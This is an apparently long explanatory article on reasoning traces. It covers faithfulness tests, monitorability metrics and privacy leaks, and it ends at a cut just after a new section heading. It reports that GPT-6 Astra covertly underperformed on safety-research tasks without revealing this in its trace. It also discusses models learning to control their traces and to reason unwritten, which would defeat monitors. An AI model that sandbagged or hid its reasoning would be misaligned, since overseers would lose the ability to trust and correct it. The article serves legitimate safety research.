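Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the chain of thought by altering the text. Lanham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, did this in several ways in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the chain of thought short and made the model answer from what remained, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, and replaced the text with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after all these changes, the model probably didn't need the text. How much answers depended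 on the chain of thought varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended on it less than smaller ones did.

Filler text, which contains no reasoning, did not help models from 2023. Gekhman and colleagues found that it accounts for part of the gain from reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so in newer models the length of a trace can matter independently of its content.

Reasoning models make the editing tests harder to interpret, because they have learned in training to check their work. A model may notice the inserted mistake, write "wait", and correct it. The answer then stays the same, as if it didn't depend on the trace, even though the model made the correction in the trace. Truncation can mislead in a similar way. If a model finds the 4 blue golf balls a third of the way through and spends the rest of the trace checking, cutting the second half doesn't change the answer,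 even if the first third was essential. Having to answer from half a trace is also unusual for a model, much like having to answer from an empty one.

### Unlearning a step

Editing a chain of thought doesn't change the model's weights. If a researcher deletes "Belcor is in Lyon", the model can still recall the fact, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the fact was irrelevant. Tutek and colleagues proposed a method to address this problem in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025). They take one sentence from a model's chain of thought and adjust the weights so that the model becomes much less likely to produce it. Then they ask the original question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful, because they take the change to mean that the answer and the sentence relied on the same stored information.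 They also check that the model answers other questions as it did before. Across four models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, unlearning a key step frequently changed the answer.

This inference holds only if unlearning some other text would have left the answer unchanged. A 2026 control experiment found that this condition often fails, because irrelevant text and shuffled text also scored as faithful when unlearned. Shuffled text still contains the right names, so unlearning it might suppress the relevant fact by accident, but that can't explain the result for irrelevant text. More likely, the change to the weights disturbs the model enough to change answers it was unsure of. Its answers to other questions can stay the same if it is more sure of them, in which case the check on other questions would not detect the problem.

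The control removes most of the original test's value, because a changed answer no longer distinguishes a step the model used from one it didn't. It is not evidence that the traces were unfaithful. A repaired test would have to report the difference between the effects of unlearning a real step and unlearning unrelated text of the same length. If the first flipped 30% of answers and the second flipped 26%, only the four extra points would count as evidence that the model used the step. Even then, the model has to answer the test's final question without written steps, which for a reasoning model means forcing an empty trace.

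### Traces as evidence for a monitor

Although none of these tests measures faithfulness cleanly, many safety researchers want developers to protect the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this. They argue that reinforcement learning does not directly score the trace, much as it does not directly score the network's internal activity. The trace may therefore contain things that training penalises in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave, and an automated monitor can read it and flag the interaction. Hard tasks also help monitoring, because a model that needs a long chain of dependent steps has to write some of them down.

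The same argument explains why the paper calls the opportunity fragile. Developers may start to reward traces for looking acceptable, as DeepSeek did in one stage of R1's training. Longer reinforcement learning may make traces less readable, and new architectures may let models reason at length without words. Around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere signed the paper, according to TNW (2026).

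A reasoning trace can omit steps and still be useful to a monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an overseer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, uses long multiplication to show how this differs from faithfulness. If a model knows that 2 × 2 = 4 and skips that step, its trace is not fully faithful, but a monitor that also knows it can still follow the trace. Monitoring fails when the trace lacks information that the monitor can't supply, or contains it in a form the monitor can't read. Guan and colleagues consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement and perhaps impossible to measure.

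The measure they use instead, g-mean², comes from their paper *Monitoring Monitorability*:

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is the share of cases with a given property, such as use of a hint, that the monitor flags. The true-negative rate is the share of the other cases that it does not flag. A monitor with a true-positive rate of 80% and a true-negative rate of 90% has a g-mean² of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If only 2% of responses contain misbehavior, a monitor that never flags anything is right 98% of the time, but its g-mean² is zero. A monitor that flags everything also scores zero, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25.

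The score depends on both the monitor and the model it watches, so a better monitor can raise it even if the model doesn't change. It measures only what a reader can predict and is not a direct measure of the model's computation.

### What OpenAI measured in 2025

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some generalise hint tests by changing something in the model's situation and testing whether a monitor can find the reason for the changed behaviour. Others use problems with only a few valid solution paths, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and test whether the monitor can identify which path the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether code cheats its tests.

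The hint-style evaluations need a correction for chance. Guan and colleagues sample each problem 30 times without the change and 30 times with it, and estimate the effect as

TE = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ and p₀ are the rates of the target behaviour with and without the change. Suppose a model picks option C in 20% of samples without a hint and in 80% with it. The effect is 0.6, and TE / p₁ is 0.75. If the hint never pushes the model away from C, it accounts for only three quarters of the C answers, and a monitor can't be expected to find it behind the rest.

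OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so. Its comparison included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small model distilled from R1. In almost every setting, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Monitors did very badly on Scruples, a task about sycophancy, in which a model changes its behaviour to please the user. This is consistent with the hint studies, since a model doesn't need to reason step by step to agree with someone.

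Larger models were harder to monitor than smaller ones at the same level of ability. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude and compared them at matched scores on mathematics, science and coding. A small model with a long trace could often replace a large model with a short one and be easier to monitor, but it used more compute or gave slightly weaker results. OpenAI calls this extra compute or lost performance a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and a middle-sized one fell well off the trend.

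Follow-up questions also helped the monitors. After the model had answered, the researchers asked it a question such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, with the original trace still in its context. Monitors that read the new trace improved more than monitors that read only the new reply. The models' reasoning revealed more than their replies did, even when the question was direct.

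Korbak and colleagues had worried about the effect of reinforcement learning on monitorability, but the 2025 results were mildly reassuring. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, average monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. However, on certain tasks where the model could manage with less reasoning, including science questions with a hint, traces shortened during training and monitorability fell.

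Another apparent decline was a statistical artefact. In an evaluation of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, g-mean² seemed to drop late in one run. Guan and colleagues later found that the model was hardly sandbagging by then. The original analysis had kept every problem with an estimated effect above zero, but when the true effect is zero, about half of the estimates are above zero by chance. The analysis therefore marked the monitor down for failing to detect sandbagging that hadn't happened.

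The new method splits each problem's samples, using 18 per condition to decide whether an effect exists and 12 to measure monitorability. A problem qualifies only if its estimated effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or a gap of roughly 30 percentage points when the behaviour occurs about half the time. From around step 600, fewer than a tenth of the sandbagging problems qualified, too few to report a score.

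### Whether models can control their traces

A trace is better evidence of what the model computes if the model can't easily change it on request. In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers at three universities published CoT-Control, a test of this with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task gives the model a question and a rule for its trace. For example, the model may have to answer a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome" in its trace. The model's controllability score is the share of its traces that follow the rule.

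Models rarely followed rules about how to write their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models under 10%. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* also ranks R1 lowest but gives a top score of about 15.4%. By either figure, the models followed such rules less often in their reasoning than in their final answers, where The Decoder reports rates of 37.8% to 69.3%. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noted in its trace that it had broken the rule, and then used it four more times.

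OpenAI called this good news for monitoring, since a model that can't leave a word out of its reasoning when asked may also be unable to disguise a plan. Among the open models it tested, larger ones had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and control fell with further training and longer thinking.

The low scores did not last. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, gave these results for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

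| Model | Traces that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 0.3%, but at a length of 10,000 characters, and length makes a large difference, so its figure doesn't belong in the same series. In China, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI also found recent models better at leaving specified content out of their traces, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI limited the finding to models with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use.

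It is uncertain whether the jump to 60.9% reflects a loss of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether more control leads to less monitorability in practice, and cites work in which a small amount of fine-tuning raised control scores. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI later found that models with more control were no better at getting past monitors in some tests, and cautioned that the ability to change a trace doesn't prove an intention to deceive.

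The effect of reinforcement learning on control is also unsettled. The March study found that training on problems with checkable answers cut control by more than a factor of ten. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. Both results can be true because reinforcement learning covers many tasks and rewards. But developers can no longer rely on ordinary training to keep control low.

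### Solving problems without writing

Models' control over their written reasoning would matter less if they still had to write out their steps to solve hard problems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleagues therefore also studied what models can do without written steps. They found that this ability improves with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity in the base model.

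Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the basic aim of pretraining, so if Pachocki and colleagues are right, ordinary progress in language models also increases their unwritten computation, without anyone intending it. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten computation, and asks all frontier developers to publish this correlation for their models. Pachocki and colleagues call both unwritten ability and control imperfect proxies, but conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they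 scale.

AISI reached a similar conclusion from tests of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网's account of the institute's work, GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems without written working that were estimated to take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way were estimated to take a student about 6 minutes.

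*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a broader set of tasks to make a separate estimate of the task length, in human working time, at which Astra succeeds half the time without a chain of thought. It puts this length between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. The post also cites an AISI estimate of 30 minutes on mathematics, lower than the 40 minutes in the Chinese report. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, but the size of the jump is harder to dismiss. The same group's earlier median forecast was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade.

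Astra's gains were especially clear on tasks that require sequential steps, such as following a chain of look-ups. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote, "It looks like it can solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head." A few months earlier, he had found that no model did much better than chance at recalling four facts in a row.

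A problem that takes a student 40 minutes is still short compared with the long tasks agents now carry out. 凤凰网 reports that AISI considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

OpenAI has also described a case in which Astra's traces left out something important about its behaviour. According to the company's report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed around capabilities. In most of the work sessions where researchers had first noticed the problem, the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said that there was no evidence of a strategy, and suggested that the model found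 the tasks dubious and didn't want to refuse openly. Some traces did contain brief ethical doubts that were informative about the behaviour, but a reader would have needed to know what to look for.

### Looped and latent reasoning

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it produces the next token. If a 60-layer network runs its middle 40 layers three times, each token passes through 20 + 3 × 40 = 140 layers, with no more weights than before. The extra passes can carry out steps that build on one another and that a standard model would have to write down. Zhang and colleagues' small two-hop model benefited from a second pass of this kind.

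Latent reasoning is the broader term for intermediate work that stays in the model's internal numbers. Some latent designs go further than looping and feed the network's last internal vector back in as the next input, where a standard model would feed in a token. A vector with thousands of components can carry far more information than a token from a vocabulary of 200,000, which carries at most about 18 bits, and no human or monitor can read the vector as text. A looped model still produces a token after each set of passes, so it can write an ordinary trace. Looping reduces how much the model needs to write but doesn't by itself hide anything.

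Much of the public argument about Astra has mixed these ideas with rumour. OpenAI itself reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, as quoted by The Stack. The architectural explanation came from the press. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeated the claim from TechCrunch.

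| Claim about GPT-6 Astra | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Its traces are substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' | OpenAI's system card |
| It controls its traces far better than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests, as reported by Financial Express |
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information; draganover still wrote "reportedly" in December |
| It uses recurrent depth only to a limited degree | Press reports, relayed by Tech Brew |
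| OpenAI limited the visibility of its outputs to gain capability | Press reports; unconfirmed by OpenAI as of 5 September, according to TNW |

Pachocki responded to the coverage by saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW. In the November study, he and his co-authors say in general terms that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. This is compatible with Astra being looped but doesn't establish that it is. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) also treats the architecture as a rumour, and asks whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning.

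Greater ability could explain much of the change without any new architecture. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes both explanations. A model can need fewer written steps because it is more capable and has fewer mistakes to recover from, or because it is looped and does more work per token. Telling the two apart requires comparing looped and ordinary models of similar ability, which outsiders cannot do with Astra. The decline is not limited to one company, since Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, was harder still to monitor through its traces in some of OpenAI's tests.

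Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability that a model has lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tests a form of further training that uses neither labels for bad behaviour nor feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. The method substantially restored monitorability in models whose traces had become less informative, for instance because earlier training had compressed them or penalised them for what a monitor saw. It also helped monitors better predict the safety-related behaviour of models that had not been degraded, on three benchmarks. It is unclear how much this would help with a model like Astra, which can solve some hard problems without writing a trace.

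## How reasoning traces expose private data and capabilities

A reasoning trace can repeat much of what the model has read, even if it leaves out much of the model's computation. When a hospital connects a model to patient files, the prompt may contain names, diagnoses and insurance numbers, and a reasoning model often copies them into its trace while it reasons about whether it may share them. On other tasks, the trace contains a worked method for solving a hard problem, which a competitor could use to train its own model. Developers therefore have reasons to keep traces from customers, even though the traces are useful to researchers and monitors.

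Reasoning traces can leak private data from the prompt, and they can also reveal facts in the weights that a developer has tried to unlearn. These problems differ because the model doesn't have to recall data that is already in its prompt. To keep that data private, the model only has to avoid copying it into the trace.

### Why traces copy private data

Suppose an assistant is booking a restaurant table and has the user's full profile in its prompt. The restaurant asks how old the user is. A reasoning model often starts by writing that the restaurant wants the user's age, that the user is 34, and that a booking doesn't normally require this. Its answer then declines to give the age, but the model has already written it in the reasoning trace.

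Much of this research uses the standard of contextual integrity, which judges a disclosure by who receives the information and for what purpose. The refusal is right by that standard. A doctor may need a patient's medication history, but a travel website doesn't. A trace has no fixed recipient, since depending on the product it might go to nobody, to the user's screen, to a log file or into the next turn of the conversation.

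Copying a value, such as an age, from the prompt into its reasoning can help a model, most clearly when it has to work out the answer. The model gains less than when it writes down a fact from its weights, because it can already read the prompt, but copying puts the relevant entry next to the question, where later steps can use it. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models three invented personal records and a rule that each person could receive only their own data. The logged-in user then asked for facts derived from the other records, such as how many years older or younger someone was. Each question came with two versions of the record that had different right answers, so guessing would rarely succeed on both.

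Qwen3 8B got both versions right in 19% of pairs with reasoning off and 75% with reasoning on. Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, rose from 26% to 91%. In their traces for the age question, the models retrieved the birth dates and subtracted one from the other. Every one of those correct answers broke the confidentiality rule, so the improved accuracy also meant more privacy violations.

Training does little to discourage models from copying protected data, since reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only the final answer and the format. Apertus is an unusually detailed example because its developers published how they trained it. According to Otroshi Shahreza, its reinforcement learning used 349,300 prompts in mathematics, code and other checkable tasks, and no safety prompts. Later stages trained it to give preferred replies and, for the 8B model, to follow a written charter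 of values, but with reasoning turned off. Apertus 8B already exposed protected data in 88% of replies after its initial fine-tuning, and the rate was 87% to 91% after the later stages, so reinforcement learning didn't cause the problem and the training that followed didn't fix it.

### Assistants with a user's profile

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary and reasoning models as personal assistants. They generated 20 fictional profiles with 26 entries each, from names and addresses to medication and religious beliefs, and tested each profile in eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. They used one prompt for each entry in each situation, 4,160 in total. A model's utility score is the share of appropriate entries it discloses, and its privacy score is the share of prompts on which it discloses nothing inappropriate. GPT-4o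 mini extracted the personal data from traces and answers separately.

The reasoning models were instructed to replace personal data in their traces with placeholders such as `<name>`, but placeholders appeared in only 0.24% to 5.37% of traces. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of the eight models. These figures slightly overstate how often the models broke the instruction, because a trace that mentions "the user's age" without giving a number doesn't need a placeholder. The share of traces containing real personal data is more informative. It was 19% for s1, 78% for its successor s1.1, and roughly half for each of the other six models. R1 was among those six even though DeepSeek had scored its traces for harmlessness during training, but that score may not have covered a user's own data.

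To find out why models leaked, Green and colleagues labelled 100 leaking traces and 100 leaking answers by hand. About three quarters of the trace leaks were simple recollection, in which the model wrote out an entry's value while considering a request for it. The causes of answer leaks were more varied. In 39.8%, the model misjudged what the situation called for. In others, it treated some data as less sensitive than the rest or assumed that anyone who asked could be trusted. Only 9.4% came from reasoning text that the model repeated in its answer. Teaching a model to judge better who should see which data might therefore do little to reduce leaks in its traces.

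Text from a trace can still reach the user by accident. In one example, R1 refused to give a user's age, then started reasoning again after the closing tag and wrote that the user was 41. Green and colleagues searched answers for phrases that typically open a trace and found them in 5.55% of answers on average, and in 26.4% of s1's answers. Users could also extract private data from the reasoning deliberately. In 24.7% of cases on average, adding a simple instruction made a model reveal at least one private item from its reasoning that a similar instruction aimed at the system prompt had not revealed.

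The obvious remedy is to remove personal data from the trace before the model answers. Green and colleagues let each model finish reasoning, had a detector replace every personal value with a placeholder, and then had the model answer from the edited trace. Privacy in the answers improved by 3.13 percentage points on average, but utility fell by 8.13 points. The effect on utility varied widely between models. The four R1 models distilled from Llama and Qwen lost 12 to 15 points, while QwQ-32B lost 2 and the full-size R1 gained 5.

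Another experiment by Green and colleagues suggests that models can take values from the prompt rather than from their traces. The researchers changed the wording of a value in the trace, for instance from "Female" to "Woman", and left the prompt as it was. Most models then used the prompt's wording in their answers. Since the prompt still contained every value after the traces were cleaned, missing information can't easily explain the lost utility. The researchers suspect that the placeholders made models more cautious, so that they withheld data they should have shared. The eight-point loss is good evidence that anonymising traces this way makes assistants less useful, but weaker evidence that an assistant has to copy data in order to use it.

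### More discreet answers and leakier traces

Longer reasoning can make a model's answers more careful with private data while making its trace more likely to contain such data. Green and colleagues showed this by controlling the length of reasoning in three models. Whenever a model began to end its reasoning early, their software replaced the closing tag with words such as "But, wait". As the length rose from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the privacy score of the answers rose by 9.85 points on average, and the share of traces containing at least one private value rose by 12.35 points. Two of the models also became less useful because they withheld more data of every kind. The inserted words may have caused some of this caution, because they prompt the model to doubt its last conclusion. A model that reasons for longer without them might behave differently.

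Two leak rates describe the overall effect. Let A be the share of replies that leak in the answer, whatever the trace contains, and H the share that leak only in the trace. Total exposure is then

E = A + H

With reasoning off there is no trace, so H is zero and exposure equals the answer-leak rate. Turning reasoning on increases exposure whenever

H > A(off) − A(on)

In words, exposure rises if the new leaks in the trace outnumber the leaks that reasoning removes from the answer.

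Otroshi Shahreza measured both rates with the three-record set-up. The scenarios covered five kinds of organisation, including a hospital's patient portal and a tax office, with requests in six languages. Users asked directly for another person's data, gave a false insurance number and asked the model to correct it, or asked for all the records as a summary. Across four families of models, between 3% and 49% of complete replies leaked protected data only in the trace. The trade-off was clearest in Qwen3 8B, where reasoning cut answer leaks from 55% to 42%, but another 23% of replies leaked only in the trace, which brought total exposure to 65%.

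*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an agent benchmark, found a similar split for private information that appears in no single document. In one example, an assistant is preparing an expense report for a user's manager. A bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a lunch, the contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about non-compete clauses. None of these is very revealing alone, but an assistant that combines them can tell the manager that the user is looking for another job. The benchmark, first published in December 2025 and later revised to include newer models, has 1,000 invented cases like this, and in each one the agent can finish its task without stating the sensitive conclusion.

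The benchmark tested four models with reasoning off and on. Reasoning lowered the average share of answers that leaked from 89.4% to 81.4%, but 82.4% of traces stated or clearly implied the conclusion. Of the 4,000 replies with reasoning on, 2,855 leaked in both the trace and the answer, 440 only in the trace, 402 only in the answer, and 303 in neither. In total, 92.4% of these replies leaked in at least one of the two places.

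| Test | Answer leaks, reasoning off | Answer leaks, reasoning on | Leaks only in the trace | Total exposure, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otroshi Shahreza, Qwen3 8B | 55% | 42% | 23% | 65% |
| Otroshi Shahreza, Apertus 8B | 69% | 79% | 8% | 87% |
| Qiao and colleagues, average of four models | 89.4% | 81.4% | 11.0% | 92.4% |

The three-point rise in exposure in the last row is small enough to be uncertain, because another model graded the leaks and human reviewers agreed with its grades only about 90% of the time. Grading error is less likely to explain the trace-only leaks, which account for more than a tenth of all replies. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Qiao and colleagues designed every case to induce the agent to disclose private data.

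Reading the traces would not have caught the 402 answer-only leaks, in which the trace did not contain the conclusion. These were about one in eight of the replies whose answers leaked. The model may have combined the clues without writing that down, or only while composing the answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a trace-leak rate of 67.7%, much lower than the rates of the other three models. This may be because the researchers saw only summaries of its reasoning, which may omit the relevant line. Google's service has returned such summaries for earlier Gemini models.

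Reasoning can help a model be discreet by letting it apply a rule before it answers. When Qiao and colleagues added an instruction to share only what the task required, answer leaks fell from 81.4% to 69.8% with reasoning on, but only from 89.4% to 87.1% with reasoning off. Reasoning also lets the model piece together clues to private information, which is why they propose that it can both reduce and increase leakage. A model checking whether it may reveal a diagnosis also tends to write the diagnosis down first, so the reasoning that makes the answer safer leaks the diagnosis itself.

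Reasoning doesn't always make answers safer, as leaks in Apertus 8B's answers rose by ten points with reasoning on. Otroshi Shahreza attributes the differences between models to what they do with the record. In one test, the user claimed to be somebody's authorised representative while logged in under a partner's account. Gemma 4 12B compared the two identities in its reasoning and gave out the data in 3% of cases, down from 84% without reasoning. Qwen3 8B explained the mismatch away and gave out the data in 91% of cases, about as often as without reasoning.

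### Who can read the trace

Measuring total exposure makes sense if the wrong person might read any trace. If nobody outside the operator's secure systems can read the traces, the answer-leak rate matters more, and by that measure reasoning made Qwen3 8B safer. But many products show traces to users, store them in logs that more people can open than the original records, or pass them back to the model in the next turn. Otroshi Shahreza tested passing traces back by removing the protected record after the first turn, so that only the earlier reasoning still contained it, and then asking the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 such conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while most of the other models almost never did.

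Hiding the trace doesn't always hide the information either. When asked whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. For the rest of the second group, it usually answered "no". The model had looked up the diagnosis in its reasoning before refusing. In a group where half the people have a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the probability that a given person has one from 50% to 75%. The refusal contains no name, number or medical term that a filter could catch.

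Summaries of reasoning traces only partly protect private data, because they can repeat it unless someone has designed them to leave it out. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, built 500 scenarios in which the model's instructions contain a secret that it may reveal only to users who supply a password, which is also in the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash never revealed the secret or the password in its answers to ordinary requests without the password. However, the summaries of its reasoning, which Google's service returned alongside the answers, often contained the password. In one summary, the model named both a campfire story and the password while explaining that it couldn't tell the story to a user who had forgotten the password.

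Telling models to keep personal data out of their traces has mostly failed. Otroshi Shahreza added an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning and found no significant reduction in trace-only leaks for any model, which matches what Green and colleagues saw with placeholders. The result also fits the low scores in OpenAI's early tests of trace control, though GPT-6 Astra's much better score suggests that newer models might be able to follow such instructions. But a model that can leave a patient's diagnosis out of its trace could use the same skill to leave out a plan to cheat, so better privacy may make monitoring less reliable.

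The same conflict arises more directly in training. Sam and colleagues suggest supervising traces during training so that models learn not to write down passwords and other secrets. Korbak and colleagues warned that similar training could make traces less useful for oversight. A narrow penalty for copying identifiers might reduce that usefulness less than a general reward for good behaviour would, but none of these studies tested such a penalty. Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to be more discreet, which cut leaks in its answers from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of cases, but they tested it with reasoning off, so the result doesn't apply to traces.

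Controls outside the model avoid this conflict. Sam and colleagues recommend letting ordinary software check passwords, so that the model never receives a secret it isn't allowed to share. An operator can also leave the trace intact while the model works and remove private values only from the copy it stores or displays. This would avoid the loss of utility in the *Leaky Thoughts* experiment, where the model had to answer from the cleaned text. However, a detector will still miss some private values and most inferences.

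### Traces as training material

A trace also exposes something that belongs to the developer, because it can teach another model how to solve the problem. In distillation, for a question x, a trace r and an answer y, the smaller model, or student, learns by minimising

L = −Σ log p(r_t | x, earlier trace tokens) − Σ log p(y_t | x, r, earlier answer tokens)

The first sum runs over the tokens of the trace and the second over the tokens of the answer. If the developer withholds the trace, the first sum disappears and the student has to predict y from x alone.

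A student trained only on the juggler question and its answer could learn to divide the first number, 16, by four to get 4, which fails when the fractions change. A trace that halves 16 to get 8 and then halves 8 to get 4 gives the student two easy steps, each of which follows from the text before it. The advantage of training on traces grows with the length of the calculation, because a long chain of dependent steps may not fit within the student's layers unless it learns to write them out.

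Answers to difficult questions often include some explanation, so the practical difference is smaller than in this example. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that measured the difference. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GPT-5.4 mini's responses to 10,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model solved 68.4% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, when trained on the answers alone, and 76.0% when the training data also included approximate reconstructions of the missing reasoning.

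The experiment used reconstructions rather than GPT-5.4 mini's real traces, so it doesn't show how much the real ones would have added. It also used only one student model and one subject, and some of the gain may have come from the student learning to work at greater length in general. Still, even approximate reasoning helped, which suggests that competitors have useful training material even when the raw trace is withheld. Withholding the trace does prevent them from getting any fact or procedure that appears only there.

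The two kinds of exposure can combine when a company trains a student model on traces from a deployed assistant. If those traces contain customers' records, the student learns to predict the records along with the reasoning. An operator could have deleted the records from a prompt, but they may now be in the student's weights, and removing them from there requires unlearning.

### Whether developers should publish traces

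OpenAI withheld o1's raw traces partly to protect its competitive advantage. A competitor that can collect traces in bulk can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation, and get some of the benefit of expensive training for the price of the queries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all now withhold raw reasoning, and Panfilov and colleagues describe similar motives at all three, along with concern about leaking sensitive information. Traces can also contain harmful instructions that the final answer leaves out.

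OpenAI also gave monitoring as a reason for hiding raw traces. A company that shows them to millions of users will want them to be polite, accurate and free of embarrassing remarks, and the easiest way to achieve that is to train them. If only the company reads the traces, it can leave them rough, which may make them more informative. This argument is convincing only if the company reads the traces and doesn't train them to look presentable, and customers can't verify either.

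Withholding reasoning traces does not reliably keep them private. Panfilov and colleagues recovered withheld traces from commercial services and found at least one real sensitive item in the traces of 4.9% of 6,708 publicly shared sessions.

Much of the case for publishing traces rests on research that would be impossible without them. Green and colleagues tested only open models, partly because many commercial services don't return raw traces. Qiao and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.4 out of their comparison of traces and answers, and Sam and colleagues could not see the reasoning of o3 or o4-mini. The published leak rates therefore come mainly from developers that release their traces. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that withholds its traces has fixed the problem or has a worse one. They have the same difficulty judging claims about monitorability. For example, the public evidence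 about GPT-6 Astra comes largely from OpenAI's own tests.

Users also benefit from readable traces, because they can notice when a model has misread the question or relied on a fact it invented, and can see what they are paying for when a service charges for reasoning tokens. They can also find and remove private information before sharing a log of a conversation. If the service has encrypted the reasoning, they can delete an address from the visible text but can't find or remove it in the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues recommend removing all reasoning data from such logs before publishing them if the session involved anything private.

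Some of this trust would be misplaced, because traces often omit influences on the answer. A user who reads a trace as a full explanation may be worse informed than one who has only an answer and knows it needs checking. This is a reason to label traces carefully, and summaries just as carefully, since users can't compare them with the original traces.

Distillation is also a reason for everyone to favour openness, except the company that paid for the original training. Much of the safety research on reasoning depends on DeepSeek's distilled models. But openness also gives capable models to people who may remove their safeguards, so its value depends partly on how dangerous the transferred abilities are. The policy for releasing a small model's mathematics traces should therefore differ from the policy for releasing the strongest model's biology traces.

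The privacy argument for withholding traces is strongest when the reader is not the person the data is about, as in a hospital portal or an office assistant with access to other people's files. It is weak for a personal assistant whose user already knows everything in the profile. The commercial argument applies to bulk access, which would let competitors train on the traces. An outside evaluator may need only a few thousand traces, chosen by the evaluator and delivered unedited, and developers could provide these without giving competitors much to train on. Outsiders could then check leak rates and claims about monitoring. Ordinary users would benefit little, however, and researchers would still need the company's permission to study its model.

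## How reasoning changes refusals and the release of harmful knowledge

Withholding a reasoning trace limits who can read any dangerous method in it, but the model has still written that method. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. A reasoning phase gives the model more time to recognise that a request is harmful, but also more room to work out the harmful answer.

### From the first word to the whole trace

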